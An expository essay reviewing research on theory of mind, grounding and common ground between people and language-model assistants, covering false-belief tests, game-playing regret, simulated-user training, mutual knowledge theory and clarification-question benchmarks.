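Most tests of theory of mind in language models are based on one that psychologists devised for children. In that test, Sally puts a ball in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves the ball to a box. The child then has to say where Sally will look for it. A child who answers "in the basket" understands that Sally can have a false belief. The versions for language models use longer stories and multiple-choice questions.

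If a language model passes a theory-of-mind test, we can be less confident than we would be with a child that it could do the same with a different toy in a different room. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind (2026)* compared GPT-4o's inferences in two settings with equivalent structures. Its inferences about beliefs in one setting predicted those in the other fairly well, with a correlation of 0.78. Its inferences about desires, and its joint inferences about beliefs and desires, did not carry over reliably. GPT-4o is an old model, but the result gives reason to doubt that a high score on one kind of story measures a general ability.

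### Predicting a partner and responding to one

Even a system that predicts people well may not respond to them well. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call the ability to predict what another agent will do *literal* theory of mind. *Functional* theory of mind is the ability to choose one's own actions well in the light of the other agent's behaviour. They measure the literal kind by how often the predictions are right, and the functional kind by regret:

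regret = Σ (reward of the best possible player − reward actually earned)

The sum runs over all rounds, and the best possible player is the one who does best against this particular partner.

The simplest experiment used rock-paper-scissors, with one point for a win, none for a tie and minus one for a loss. The opponent made the same move in all 100 rounds. If that move is rock, the best player always plays paper and earns one point per round. A player that picks at random averages zero points, so its regret, the gap between its score and the best player's, is 1 per round.

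| Player | Opponent's moves predicted correctly | Regret per round | Regret if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Llama-2 70B Chat | 92% | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 97% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled 32B | 64% | 0.07 | 0.54 |

Llama-2 could predict that its opponent would play rock, but it still played almost as if it were choosing at random. Random play is the textbook strategy against a clever opponent because nobody can exploit it, but it works poorly against an opponent who always plays the same move. Mixtral had the same problem in two other games, the prisoner's dilemma and a game in which both players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes.

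Riemer and colleagues tried putting Mixtral's own prediction into its prompt before it moved, but its regret was still 0.64. They then told a newer model, Llama-3 70B, exactly what the opponent was about to play. Its regret was 0.24, about three times that of the simple program, which had to find the pattern for itself. Since Llama-3 had been given the opponent's next move, it had nothing left to infer about the opponent, and the remaining failure was in working out the best reply. The researchers suspect that the models struggled to reason over a long record of past rounds.

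DeepSeek's model, by contrast, played better than the simple program but predicted the opponent much worse, so the predictions it gave when asked did not guide its play. Against an opponent that copied its previous move, it did very well in the coordination game but badly in the other two.

All these models are old, and current ones may have no trouble with such games. But *Belief Without Behavior* (2026), a study of 16 models that can process images, found a similar gap. Telling the models how deeply to reason about others' beliefs did not reliably change their behaviour to match. Most failed to give nonverbal signals that pointed in a consistent direction, and when a signal was usable, the models that received it did not act on it.

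Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026), in *DialToM*, looked for the gap in real conversations from counselling, emotional support and appeals for charity. In one task, 14 models read an extract and picked the best description of what a speaker believed, wanted, intended, felt, knew or trusted. In the other, they saw only the six correct descriptions and picked how the conversation continued from four options. Guessing would score 25 percent on either task.

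GPT-5 scored 93 to 95 percent on the first task, depending on the type of conversation, and 15 to 17 percent on the second. DeepSeek V3 scored at least 97 percent on the first task and at most 12 percent on the second. Gemini 3 Pro was the exception, scoring 80 to 87 percent on the second task. On a 20-item sample of that task, a professional counsellor answered every item correctly, while Gemini 3 Pro and a second expert each got 16 right.

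These scores probably exaggerate the gap. A model that couldn't connect mental states to behaviour would guess and score about 25 percent, so a model that scores 12 percent must systematically favour wrong answers. GPT-4o wrote the wrong continuations, and their style may have biased other language models towards them, a risk that Yadav and colleagues acknowledge. When they replaced these continuations with extracts from unrelated conversations, GPT-5 scored 62 to 95 percent, but that version is easy to solve by matching topics. Scores also rose as the researchers restored more of the conversation, which a thinking partner would normally have.

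The paper's second task, like its first, tests literal theory of mind as Riemer and colleagues define it, because the model predicts a conversation and never has to decide how to help anyone in it. The paper describes this second task as a test of functional theory of mind.

### Asking for the inference and the answer together

The Python scenario comes closer to a functional test, because the model has to propose a solution. Ruan and colleagues wrote 390 such scenarios about software, personal preferences, culture and education. In each, the user's request rests on a false or outdated belief. In one example, someone tries to dissolve sesame paste in boiling water as if it were a stock cube. One model suggested adding egg yolk or cornstarch to make it blend. GPT-5 explained that the paste doesn't belong in the pot and described how to prepare it.

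The researchers compared several ways of asking for a solution. The table gives average scores for two of the six models they tested.

| What the model did | GPT-5.6-Sol | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Answered directly | 24 | 20 |
| Reasoned step by step, then answered | 26 | 21 |
| Inferred the user's beliefs and background, and answered in the light of them | 37 | 31 |
| The same, after reading 5 turns of earlier conversation | 60 | 53 |
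| The same, after reading 10 turns | 68 | 62 |

Telling the models to think about the user improved their solutions in 22 of 24 comparisons across six models and four subjects, while telling them to think harder made almost no difference. The models could already make some of these inferences when asked about the user separately, but they didn't use that ability well when asked only for a solution. So the third premise is false of what models do by default, but adding a sentence or two to the prompt can make it truer.

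How much the instruction would help in ordinary use is unclear. Every user in these scenarios is mistaken, so a prompt that asks what the user believes is also a strong hint that something is wrong with the request. About half of the real instructions in the coding records were fine, and a model that always looks for false beliefs might start to question those too. The earlier conversation also raised scores by much more than the instruction did, and it contains information about the problem as well as the user. The researchers tested direct answers only without that conversation, so they did not measure what the instruction adds when a model has one to read. (Qwen3.8-27B also marked the answers, including its own, though its marks for solutions matched those of human experts 83 percent of the time.)

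### Four ways to improve theory of mind

If theory of mind makes a better partner, improving a model's theory of mind should improve its help. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four methods that other researchers had developed for story tests. Two change only the prompt. "Foresee and reflect" has the model anticipate what the user will need next, and "perspective-taking" has it first consider what the user knows, wants and may have misunderstood. The other two change the model itself. One trains it on stories with correct answers about who believes what, and the other uses reinforcement learning to reward it for answering such questions correctly.

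The researchers applied all four methods to Llama-3.1-8B and all except reinforcement learning to GPT-4o. The resulting models held conversations about mathematics, physics and moral questions, wrote code, edited documents and gave emotional support. Another 100 people each chose a situation that mattered to them, such as a crisis at work or academic pressure, and talked to the models for three rounds. In each round they ranked replies from different versions of one model without knowing which was which, and the conversation continued from the reply they ranked highest.

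| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Maths, physics and moral questions correct | Score for counselling replies | Ranked first by participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 71.4% | 7.37 | 19% |
| Foresee and reflect | 71.0% | 7.39 | 24% |
| Perspective-taking | 69.9% | 7.49 | 23% |
| Training on stories | 69.6% | 7.36 | 23% |
| Reinforcement learning | 70.8% | 7.38 | 11% |

None of the methods made either model statistically significantly better at answering questions, coding or editing. On the questions, GPT-4o scored 83.2 percent without the methods and between 82.6 and 83.4 percent with them. The only significant change was a 6.6-point drop in Llama's physics score after training on stories.

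The methods helped more with emotional support. Both prompts raised GPT-4o's score for counselling replies from 7.37 to 7.58, with gains in listening and empathy. Some of the improvement may have little to do with theory of mind, since the "foresee and reflect" prompt also included an instruction to keep a supportive tone. Both kinds of training lowered Llama's scores for ethical conduct.

The participants hardly noticed any difference. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between people's rankings from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), was 0.015 for the GPT-4o versions and 0.004 for the Llama versions. Gong and colleagues suggest that the improvements were too small to notice, or that people wanted different things from the conversation. They ran the ranking study only on emotional support, so it doesn't show what people would notice in a partner for coding or mathematics.

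One weakness of the study is that most of the methods did not improve theory of mind much, adding only 2 to 5 points on one set of story questions. Reinforcement learning is the most informative case because it raised Llama's score on another set from 61 to 81 percent. Yet this version was no better at helping with questions, and participants ranked it first least often, so even a large gain on story questions evidently need not make a model more helpful.

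Both base models date from 2024, and newer models might make better use of the same prompts. The choice of tasks also matters, because many of the mathematics and physics questions can be answered correctly without knowing anything about the person asking, so even perfect theory of mind would add little. Ruan and colleagues found a benefit from a similar prompt because they designed every scenario so that the user's belief mattered. The coding and editing results are harder to explain by the choice of tasks, because the user had requirements that the model had to discover.

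### Learning from what the user says next

Story tests reward a model for being right about a character. Another approach rewards it for what happens in its own conversations. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach because ordinary training rewards one reply at a time. If someone asks for an article without mentioning the tone, a full draft looks more helpful than a question, even though the question might save three rounds of correction.

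Their method scores a reply by the conversation it leads to:

value of a reply = average of R(conversation so far + reply + simulated future)

R is high when the user reaches the goal, the conversation is short and a language model judges it engaging. The researchers simulated the futures by having another language model, GPT-4o-mini, play a user whose goal the assistant couldn't see. The assistant was again Llama-3.1-8B. In simulated tests, its best version solved 16.5 percent of a set of hard mathematics problems, compared with 12.5 percent for the same model with a prompt that encouraged it to ask questions. In a study with 201 people who wrote documents with an AI assistant, the training increased satisfaction by 17.6 percent and reduced the time they spent by 10.4 percent.

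This method doesn't require the assistant to describe the user's mind. If the assistant learns anything about users, it does so because that leads to better conversations.

Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, keep the simulated conversations but also train the assistant to predict the user. At each turn, the assistant chooses whether to ask a question, write a draft or submit the last draft it showed. If it chooses to write, it runs a loop the user doesn't see.

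1. It writes a draft.
2. It predicts what the user would reply.
3. A fixed set of rules classifies the predicted reply as satisfied or unsatisfied, using signs such as a question mark or the words "wrong" and "instead".
4. If the reply is unsatisfied, the assistant revises the draft and returns to step 2, up to three times. Otherwise it shows the draft to the user.

In one example, the assistant is writing about a film and predicts that the user will find the section on the villain weak. It rewrites that section before showing him a draft, and he accepts the first one he sees.

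The assistant learns to predict by comparing its expectations with what the simulated user really replies. For each draft, the prediction loss is:

prediction loss = −(1/n) log P(actual reply | conversation and drafts so far)

Here n is the length of the reply in tokens, the word fragments that language models process. If the assistant gave each token of the actual reply a probability of 0.5, the loss would be 0.69, and if it gave each one 0.1, the loss would be 2.3. Training lowers the loss. The user never sees the discarded drafts, so after each conversation the researchers also ask the simulated user how it would have replied to them.

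Training combines this loss with reinforcement learning:

total loss = task loss + weight × prediction loss

For the task loss, the assistant has four conversations about the same problem, and training makes the behaviour in the better ones more likely. Conversations are judged mainly by their final result, with a small penalty for taking up the user's time. The researchers limit the weight on learning to predict so that it never dominates learning to do the task.

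The assistant was Qwen3-8B, and a larger model from the same family simulated the user. The mathematics score is the percentage of problems solved, the coding score is the percentage of software tests passed, and the writing score measures overlap with a reference article.

| Training | Mathematics | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.1 | 34.0 | 13.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, without the loop | 74.1 | 48.9 | 17.9 |
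| Reinforcement learning with the loop | 77.8 | 47.0 | 18.0 |
| The same, with the prediction loss | 79.6 | 51.1 | 19.1 |

In mathematics, the full method scored 5.5 points higher than ordinary reinforcement learning. About two thirds of that gain came with the loop. Learning to predict the user added the other 1.8 points, which is close to the margin of error for a single comparison. But learning to predict the user raised the score in all six comparisons, and by 5 points in mathematics when the researchers removed the penalty for taking up the user's time. It also reduced the number of replies the user had to send by 8 percent in coding and 17 percent in writing.

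The loop makes this assistant act on its predictions. If it expects a complaint, it has to revise until it expects none or runs out of attempts. The methods that Gong and colleagues tested didn't link predictions to actions in this way. It is less certain that the assistant learned to understand a user. In the mathematics task, the simulated user knew the correct answer and objected to wrong ones, so the assistant could predict objections largely by spotting its own mistakes, which is a useful skill but isn't theory of mind. The coding and writing results are better evidence because the user had wishes that the assistant didn't know.

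Zeng and colleagues also tried to get the assistant to ask more questions by giving it a bonus for varying its actions. In mathematics, questions rose from none to 22 percent of its actions, and the score fell from 79.6 to 72.6. The mathematics problems were fully stated, so there was nothing to ask. The score fell by 2.1 points in coding and by 0.3 in writing, where the request left most of the document open and a third of the assistant's actions were questions even without the bonus.

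### What simulated users can and cannot show

Both training methods depend on simulated users, and so does much of Gong and colleagues' study. Simulated users allow experiments that would be impractical with people, such as those that need comments on each of thousands of discarded drafts. Researchers also know a simulated user's goal, so they can check whether the assistant discovered it, and they can run the same conversation many times with one thing changed.

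How much a simulation reveals about people depends on how well language models imitate them. *Humans' ALMANAC* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides data that can be used to test this imitation. The researchers had 25 pairs of people do the Map Task, a classic experiment in which a guide and a follower have the same map, but only the guide's copy shows a route. The two communicate by text while the follower tries to draw the route. The researchers paused each pair three times to ask what they were thinking. Afterwards, participants reviewed their own actions and recorded for each one what they were doing and why, what they thought their partner intended, and how clear the shared goal was. This produced 2,987 annotated actions.

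Six language models then predicted what a participant would do next. Followers could send a message, draw, erase, undo or start again. The best general model, GPT-5.5, correctly predicted a follower's next action 56 to 59 percent of the time. It was much worse at predicting what people would say. Its predicted messages scored 0.24 to 0.36 for similarity to the real ones, on a measure where identical messages score 1.

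The models were better at inferring what the two partners shared than what each kept private. They identified a follower's view of the team's goal about 70 percent of the time, but the reason for a follower's own action less than 60 percent of the time. They identified the reason for a guide's own action only about 30 percent of the time. A guide who is planning the next part of the route while checking the follower's progress reveals little of this in messages. Training a very small model on the data raised accuracy on followers' reasons to between 65 and 70 percent, but did not help with guides' reasons.

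Chen and colleagues also gave the models the participants' own notes about their thinking, which were of limited use even though they contained more than any partner could infer. GPT-5.5's predictions of followers' actions improved by about two points. Other results were mixed; with the notes, Llama 3.3 predicted followers' drawings better when the guide couldn't see the drawings and worse when the guide could. The notes may not be fully accurate, since most were written after the event, and 25 pairs is a small sample.

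If language models are this uncertain about what a real collaborator will do, a simulated user will often behave differently from a real one. The problem is worse when the simulated user and the assistant come from the same model family, as in Zeng and colleagues' study, because they may share habits that make the user easy to predict. A simulated user also starts with a fixed goal and can usually say what is wrong with a draft. Many people can't, and some discover what they want only by reading a draft they dislike. The difference is especially large in mathematics, because the simulated user already knows the answer that a real student would be asking for.

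Simulated users are best for finding out whether a method can work at all and for choosing which methods to try with people. They can't show whether people will be satisfied, trust the system appropriately or learn anything. Tests with real people have had mixed results. Wu and colleagues' training helped real writers, but Gong and colleagues' participants barely noticed improvements measured in automated tests. Zeng and colleagues have not yet tried their method with people, and call this the most important next step.

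### Explicit or implicit models of the user

Some of these results favour implicit models. Wu and colleagues' assistant got better at working with people without writing down its inferences about them. DeepSeek's model played rock-paper-scissors well but answered questions about its opponent poorly. Riemer and colleagues argue that functional theory of mind requires adapting to others but not an explicit model of them. In principle, a system could learn directly any behaviour that it could produce by consulting such a model.

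This is true in principle, but learning directly takes a lot of feedback. A hundred rounds against the same opponent provide enough. When a user asks a single question about a Python package, the assistant has no earlier attempt to learn from, and the solutions improved when it wrote down what the user probably believed. Zeng and colleagues' predicted replies are also written out, and the same loop worked better after training had made those predictions more accurate.

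An explicit model is only useful if the rest of the system uses it. *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning (2026)* describes a system that represents a person's beliefs as separate variables and predicts actions from them. When the researchers altered the inferred beliefs, the predicted actions changed systematically. By contrast, Mixtral often played the wrong move even with its prediction of the opponent's move in the prompt. An explicit model can also do harm if it is wrong, as the scenarios with another user's beliefs showed.

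The best argument for giving a thinking partner an explicit model of its users may be that people can correct it, as Ruth could correct the note about short answers. The assistant could learn her tone and pace implicitly from their conversations. It makes more sense to write down the few assumptions that would greatly change the help if they were wrong, such as what she is trying to achieve and what she already knows. Developers can then change one entry and check whether the help changes to match. For example, if they replace a note that a user has never heard of Python environments with a note that he set up both environments himself, the explanation should get much shorter.

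## Common ground between two partners

An assistant can know exactly what a user knows and still misunderstand her, because how she phrases a request depends on what she thinks the assistant knows. Colleagues have the same problem. On Monday, Nadia and Tom agree to launch a product on 3 June. On Tuesday, a memo moves the launch to 9 September, and each of them reads it alone. Both now know the new date, but neither knows that the other does. When Nadia asks, "Are you free on launch day?", Tom has to guess which day she means, because he doesn't know whether she has read the memo.

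Suppose each of them finds the other's initials on a copy of the memo. Each knows that the other has read it, but Tom doesn't know that Nadia has seen his initials. He may think she expects him to take "launch day" to mean 3 June. If their manager had read the memo aloud to them together, Tom would have no reason to wonder which date she expects him to assume, and the new date would be part of their common ground.

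### An endless list of conditions, and a way round it

Clark and Marshall, in *Definite reference and mutual knowledge*, use a series of stories like this, about two friends and a cinema listing, to work out what a speaker must be sure of before she can safely use a phrase like "launch day". For Nadia, the list begins as follows:

1. Nadia knows that the launch is on 9 September.
2. Nadia knows that Tom knows this.
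3. Nadia knows that Tom knows that she knows it.
4. Nadia knows that Tom knows that she knows that he knows it.

When she finds Tom's initials, she meets conditions 1 and 2 but not 3, because she doesn't know that he has found hers. Whenever Clark and Marshall add a condition, they can invent a more elaborate story that meets it but still allows a misunderstanding, so the list never ends. If each condition takes even a moment to check, checking them all would take forever, yet people choose phrases like this in a few seconds.

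Clark and Marshall think people sometimes stop after checking a few conditions, but doubt that this is the normal method, because anything more complex than condition 4 "can be obliterated by one glass of decent sherry". They also cite a study in which fewer than a third of twelve-year-olds could describe cartoons of thoughts nested as deeply as condition 3, although much younger children often use phrases such as "the dog" correctly.

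Their own answer is co-presence. If Nadia, Tom and the memo are openly present together, and each sees the other looking at it, she has good evidence for every condition at once. She only has to assume that he is paying attention at the same time as she is, and that he can draw the same conclusions. More generally, two people mutually know a fact if some situation meets three requirements:

- Both have reason to believe that the situation holds.
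- The situation indicates to both that each has reason to believe it holds.
- The situation indicates the fact to both.

Nadia could derive condition 3 or condition 30 from these, but she doesn't need to. She can just remember that she and Tom mutually know the date. *The simplicity of mutual knowledge* (2010) defends the infinite definition against the objection that it is psychologically implausible. The two views may be close, since a belief can have infinitely many consequences even if no one thinks them all through.

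Co-presence need not be physical, but the weaker the evidence, the more Nadia has to assume.

| Source of the common ground | Example | What Nadia has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Membership of a community | Staff know when the company's financial year ends | She and Tom mutually know that both work there, and all staff know the date |
| Physical co-presence | The memo lies on the table between them | Both attend to it at the same time and reason normally |
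| Linguistic co-presence | She told him about the memo yesterday | As for physical co-presence, and he understood her and remembers |
| Indirect co-presence | She mentions the memo, then "the author" | As for linguistic co-presence, and both know that memos have authors |

A chatbot doesn't share physical surroundings with its user, so their common ground is mostly what the user has typed and what people in general know. An assistant that can watch a user's screen or search their files knows much more, but most of that is not common ground. Suppose an assistant finds a memo in Tom's inbox about a launch date and tells him, "You'll have more time now that the launch is in September." Tom may not have read the memo, or may not know that the assistant has. The assistant could avoid this problem by saying, "Tuesday's memo moves the launch to 9 September." The more an assistant learns about its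 user outside their conversation, the more often it has to introduce a fact before relying on it.

### How partners add to their common ground

People rarely start with all the common ground they need, so they build it as they talk. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) calls this process grounding. Each contribution to a conversation has a presentation phase, in which a speaker says something for the partner to consider, and an acceptance phase, in which the partner gives evidence of having understood it.

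Clark and Brennan analyse a recorded conversation in which a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She replies, "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she answers "no". Her "have a car?" invited a repair, an attempt to fix a problem of hearing or understanding. In their view, the man succeeded in asking his question only when she began to answer, because until then neither could assume that she had understood. On the usual view, he had asked it as soon as he finished the sentence.

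The right repair depends on how much the listener took in. She may not have noticed that anyone spoke, noticed but not heard the words, heard them but not understood, or understood. Someone who missed a word needs to hear it again, but someone who doesn't know which launch Nadia means needs the launch date.

Silence is poor evidence of understanding, so people look for positive signs of it. A listener can say "uh huh", keep looking at the speaker, or make a reply that fits. A fitting reply is especially useful because it also moves the conversation on. An "uh huh" can't always need an acknowledgment of its own, because the conversation would then never get past the first sentence.

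Clark and Brennan's grounding criterion is that both people believe the listener has understood well enough for current purposes, not perfectly. How much checking this takes depends on the purpose. A person writing down a book's identification number repeats it digit by digit, but people rarely do this with gossip. An AI agent should likewise check more carefully before deleting files than before suggesting names for a cat.

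Clark and Brennan also explain why people start sentences badly, leave out names and describe things in a questioning tone, as in "the person ice skating that has two arms?" Careful planning could prevent much of this, but it would often take more work than letting the listener help. Partners therefore try to minimise their joint effort, meaning the work both do from the start of a contribution to its acceptance. *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986) describes how two people repair, expand or replace a description until both accept it.

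This principle suggests a problem with chatbots that write long answers. A model can produce a thousand words with very little effort, but if they rest on a wrong assumption, the user has to read them, find the assumption and explain the mistake. A one-line question might have taken both sides less effort. The expected value of asking, calculated earlier for the programmer with two possible goals, should therefore include the reader's effort as well as the interruption.

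### Working out what a speaker means

Partners who share some common ground can leave a lot unsaid. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) explains a mathematical model of how listeners infer the rest. The model is a form of inverse planning in which the action is the speaker's choice of words.

Suppose two people can see a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker wants to pick out one shape with a single word and says "blue". The model computes the listener's answer in three layers.

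1. A literal listener considers only whether the word is true of each object: P₀(object | word) ∝ P(object) × truth, where truth is 1 or 0. "Blue" is true of two objects, so if all three were equally likely beforehand, the blue square and the blue circle get 0.5 each.
2. A speaker chooses words by imagining that listener: P(word | object) ∝ exp(α × [log P₀(object | word) − cost]). The cost is the effort of saying the word, and α sets how reliably she picks the best one.
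3. A pragmatic listener reasons about that speaker: P₁(object | word) ∝ P(object) × P(word | object).

With α = 1 and equal costs, the speaker's choices come out like this:

| What she means | "blue" | "green" | "square" | "circle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Blue circle | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Green square | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

If she meant the blue circle, she would say "blue" only a third of the time, because "circle" would identify it for certain. If she meant the blue square, she would say "blue" half the time, because she would have no better word. Dividing 1/2 and 1/3 by their sum gives a probability of 0.6 for the blue square and 0.4 for the blue circle. The inference is stronger with a more careful speaker, and at α = 4 the probability of the blue square rises to 0.89.

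Common ground affects the calculation through P(object), which is what the listener expects the speaker to talk about, and through the list of objects. If their conversation so far has made the blue circle twice as likely a topic as the blue square, the listener gives the circle a probability of 0.57 and the square 0.43, even though the speaker could have said "circle". If a screen hides the blue circle from the speaker and the listener knows this, the speaker must mean the blue square. A listener who forgets about the screen will still give the circle a probability of 0.4.

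The model became influential after a 2012 experiment in which its predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with people's answers. Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021), in *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, note that only about 17 percent of the trials in that experiment were like the blue square puzzle, where reasoning about the speaker favours one object. In many others, the word fitted only one object, or reasoning could not help. They ran three new experiments and found that the full model did no better than a literal listener who also considers which object stands out most. Speakers did choose informative words, but listeners seldom took this into account.

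In these web games, each person saw a single puzzle and couldn't reply to the speaker, so partners who know each other may well reason more deeply. Still, the result suggests that an AI system talking to strangers shouldn't rely on them to notice hints in its wording, though it can reasonably look for hints in theirs. If an assistant calls two parts of a plan "solid" and doesn't mention the third, the user may not realise that the assistant has doubts about the third.

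### How seldom language models ask or check

Early chatbots skipped much of the work of grounding. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) took 300 conversations in which one person gave another emotional support, taught them English or asked them to donate to charity. GPT-3.5, a model then behind ChatGPT, read the conversation up to each of that person's turns and wrote its own version of the turn. The researchers checked whether each turn asked for clarification, asked a follow-up question or simply acknowledged what the other person had said. The model's turns were 77.5 percent less likely than the human ones to contain any of these grounding acts. In the emotional support conversations, the model asked follow-up questions in 11 percent of its turns, compared with 28 percent for people, and never asked for clarification.

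Preference training, which makes a model more likely to write the kind of answer raters prefer, was part of the cause. As the researchers gave a small open model more of this training, its placement of grounding acts matched people's less and less. In the training data, 14 percent of the preferred answers contained a question, compared with 18 percent of the rejected ones. Wu and colleagues designed their training on simulated conversations to correct this bias.

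Telling GPT-3.5 to ask questions when necessary raised its follow-ups in emotional support from 11 to 42 percent of turns, well above the human rate. But it still often asked at different points than people did, and its few requests for clarification matched theirs slightly less often than chance. Two people also agreed only moderately about where such acts belong, so the human turns aren't the only right answers. Still, the number of questions a model asks is a poor measure of how well it establishes common ground.

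Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, studied logs of real use from two services that ran on OpenAI's models. They compared these with conversations in which a person played the assistant.

| Share of turns | With an AI assistant | With a person as assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant clarifies | 2% | 2% |
| User clarifies | 6% | 3% |
| User corrects the assistant or rephrases a request | 23% | 7% |
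| Assistant supplies more than the user asked for | 45% | 5% |

In one study, language models were a third as likely as their users to start a clarification, but human assistants clarified just as rarely as the models did. Stronger evidence of a difference is that people had to correct or rephrase much more often with the models than with human assistants. The models tended to cover several possible meanings in one long answer instead of asking which one the user meant. This comparison is still rough because the tasks differed.

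Users were also more likely to correct or rephrase something if they had just done so. In one set of logs, 12 percent of users' first messages were corrections or rephrasings, compared with 30 percent of messages that came right after one. Early misunderstandings may cause later ones, or some requests may be difficult throughout.

The same team built a test called RIFTS from 1,740 real opening messages. Some are clear, while others leave out something important, such as what to do with a pasted piece of code. A program trained on the logs predicted whether the user would later need to correct, clarify or follow up. A model passes if it asks the right kind of question when the prediction calls for one, and otherwise just answers. The models averaged 23 percent, compared with 33 percent for choosing at random. They almost never asked a question, so they were right 96 percent of the time when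 none was needed and 2 percent of the time when one was.

Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, reached 54 percent using the same program to decide when to ask. The comparison favours this method, because a version of the program also selected the test's messages. The test counts a question as the right response to messages like "What causes tailbone pain?", where a short answer followed by a question might be better. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, but the coding agents in Ruan and colleagues' 2026 study also failed to adapt to most flawed requests.

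### A puzzle for one person and one model

Counting questions in a log doesn't show whether the partners end up understanding each other. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) therefore adapts a puzzle that psychologists have used with pairs of people. A Helper sees a target pattern of four pieces but can't see the Worker's pieces. The Worker has 24 pieces, many of them similar, and has to copy the pattern without seeing it. They exchange typed messages until they agree that the Worker has copied it. After a practice round, each pair does four puzzles with the same four pieces in different arrangements, so the names they settle on for the pieces in one puzzle should help in the next.

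Forty people each did the puzzles with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. Half were Helpers and half were Workers. Half of each group had a shared view, in which the Helper received a picture of the Worker's progress with each of the Worker's messages. The others communicated only in words.

| What work on human pairs led the researchers to expect | What happened with GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|
| More exact solutions with a shared view | Yes, clearly more |
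| Fewer errors with practice | No improvement, with or without a shared view |
| More words, questions and repairs without a shared view | About as many words, and fewer clarifications and repairs |
| Short names that both partners use | Few shared phrases, and fewer still in later puzzles |

The shared view helped because a Helper who saw a piece in the wrong place could correct it, whatever had gone wrong in the conversation. Human pairs who lose this view usually talk more to make up for it, but these pairs checked less. In one exchange, a human Worker placed a piece and asked "is that right?" The model replied that it couldn't see the Worker's progress, then gave the next instruction without asking for a description. Poelitz and colleagues suspect that people stopped checking because checking achieved so little.

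People and GPT-4.1 also named the pieces differently. People shortened their descriptions, for example to "checkerboard", as pairs of people do. GPT-4.1 kept repeating phrases like "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern" even when there was no longer any ambiguity. As Worker, it also mentioned the ID numbers its software used for the pieces, and some human Helpers adopted these in instructions such as "put ID0 on 0,0". This convention was shared but uneven, because the person had to remember the numbers or ask for a list, while the model went on using full descriptions as well.

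GPT-4.1 did not carry repairs over from one puzzle to the next. One Helper asked for a cream piece with horizontal lines, then told the model to rotate it by 90 degrees. The same piece came up in the next puzzle, and the Helper had to give the same correction again. When the partners had a shared view, the model asked for fewer clarifications as the puzzles went on, but its human partners continued to make many repairs, so it had probably just stopped asking rather than come to understand more.

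The study had only ten people in each combination of role and view. It included no human pairs, so the comparison is with earlier experiments. Many of those used speech, and typing may account for some of the differences. Poelitz and colleagues also stress that other models, prompts or interfaces could behave differently. Their results are best read as showing how one model failed, and the study is worth repeating with its successors.

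### Acts of grounding without common ground

A model can produce all the signs of grounding without having any common ground with the user. When someone mentions September, it is likely to reply "Got it, September" whether or not the date will affect anything it does next. Poelitz and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They accept that people and AI systems can come to use the same words for things, citing *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (2026) as an example, but note that a model could do so just by repeating words already in the conversation. Shaikh and Mozannar's team likewise found that AI assistants acknowledged requests too often, which gave users a false sense that the assistant had understood.

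The objection is right that the acts can't prove common ground. The correction to the rotated piece worked once, but the pair still had no lasting agreement about the piece. A successful result isn't proof either, because a Helper with a shared view can guide a Worker who doesn't understand to the right pattern one correction at a time.

A better test would follow *Unconfounding Common Ground*, a paper on experimental method in psychology, which argues that an experiment has to keep the information the same and change only whether it is common ground. Otherwise, when a speaker says "launch day" after discussing the memo with her partner, researchers can't tell whether she is relying on common ground or only on what she knows herself. Researchers could test an assistant this way by giving it the same memo in two versions of a conversation. In one, Tom has pasted the memo into the chat and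 discussed it. In the other, the assistant has found it in his files without telling him. An assistant that tracks common ground should say "the new date" in the first version and explain the change in the second. If it writes the same thing both times, it has the information but isn't tracking whether that information is common ground.

Common ground requires both remembering what a user said and knowing whether both sides accepted it. Many benchmarks can't distinguish between the two. The scoring scheme in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) gives a benchmark one point for common ground if a model has to use information from earlier turns, and two points only if the benchmark scores how the model establishes, maintains or repairs shared understanding.

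Understanding also depends on taking part in the conversation. The theory of grounding predicts that a person who overhears a conversation will understand it less well than the person being addressed, because only the addressee can question a description until it is clear. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) report that experiments have confirmed the theory's predictions about partners and overhearers. A language model that reads a full transcript of Nadia and Tom's meeting is in the overhearer's position, because it had no chance to ask what "the usual place" meant.

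In a working partnership, it matters whether Tom can rely on what he and the assistant agreed, whether the assistant notices when he hasn't agreed, and whether a correction still holds the next day. These matter more than whether a machine really knows or believes anything, though some people would say it can't have common ground otherwise. That objection depends on what knowing is, and none of these experiments can settle it. A model might do all three things without any inner experience of understanding, and a model that fails at them is a poor partner even if its replies sound warm and understanding.

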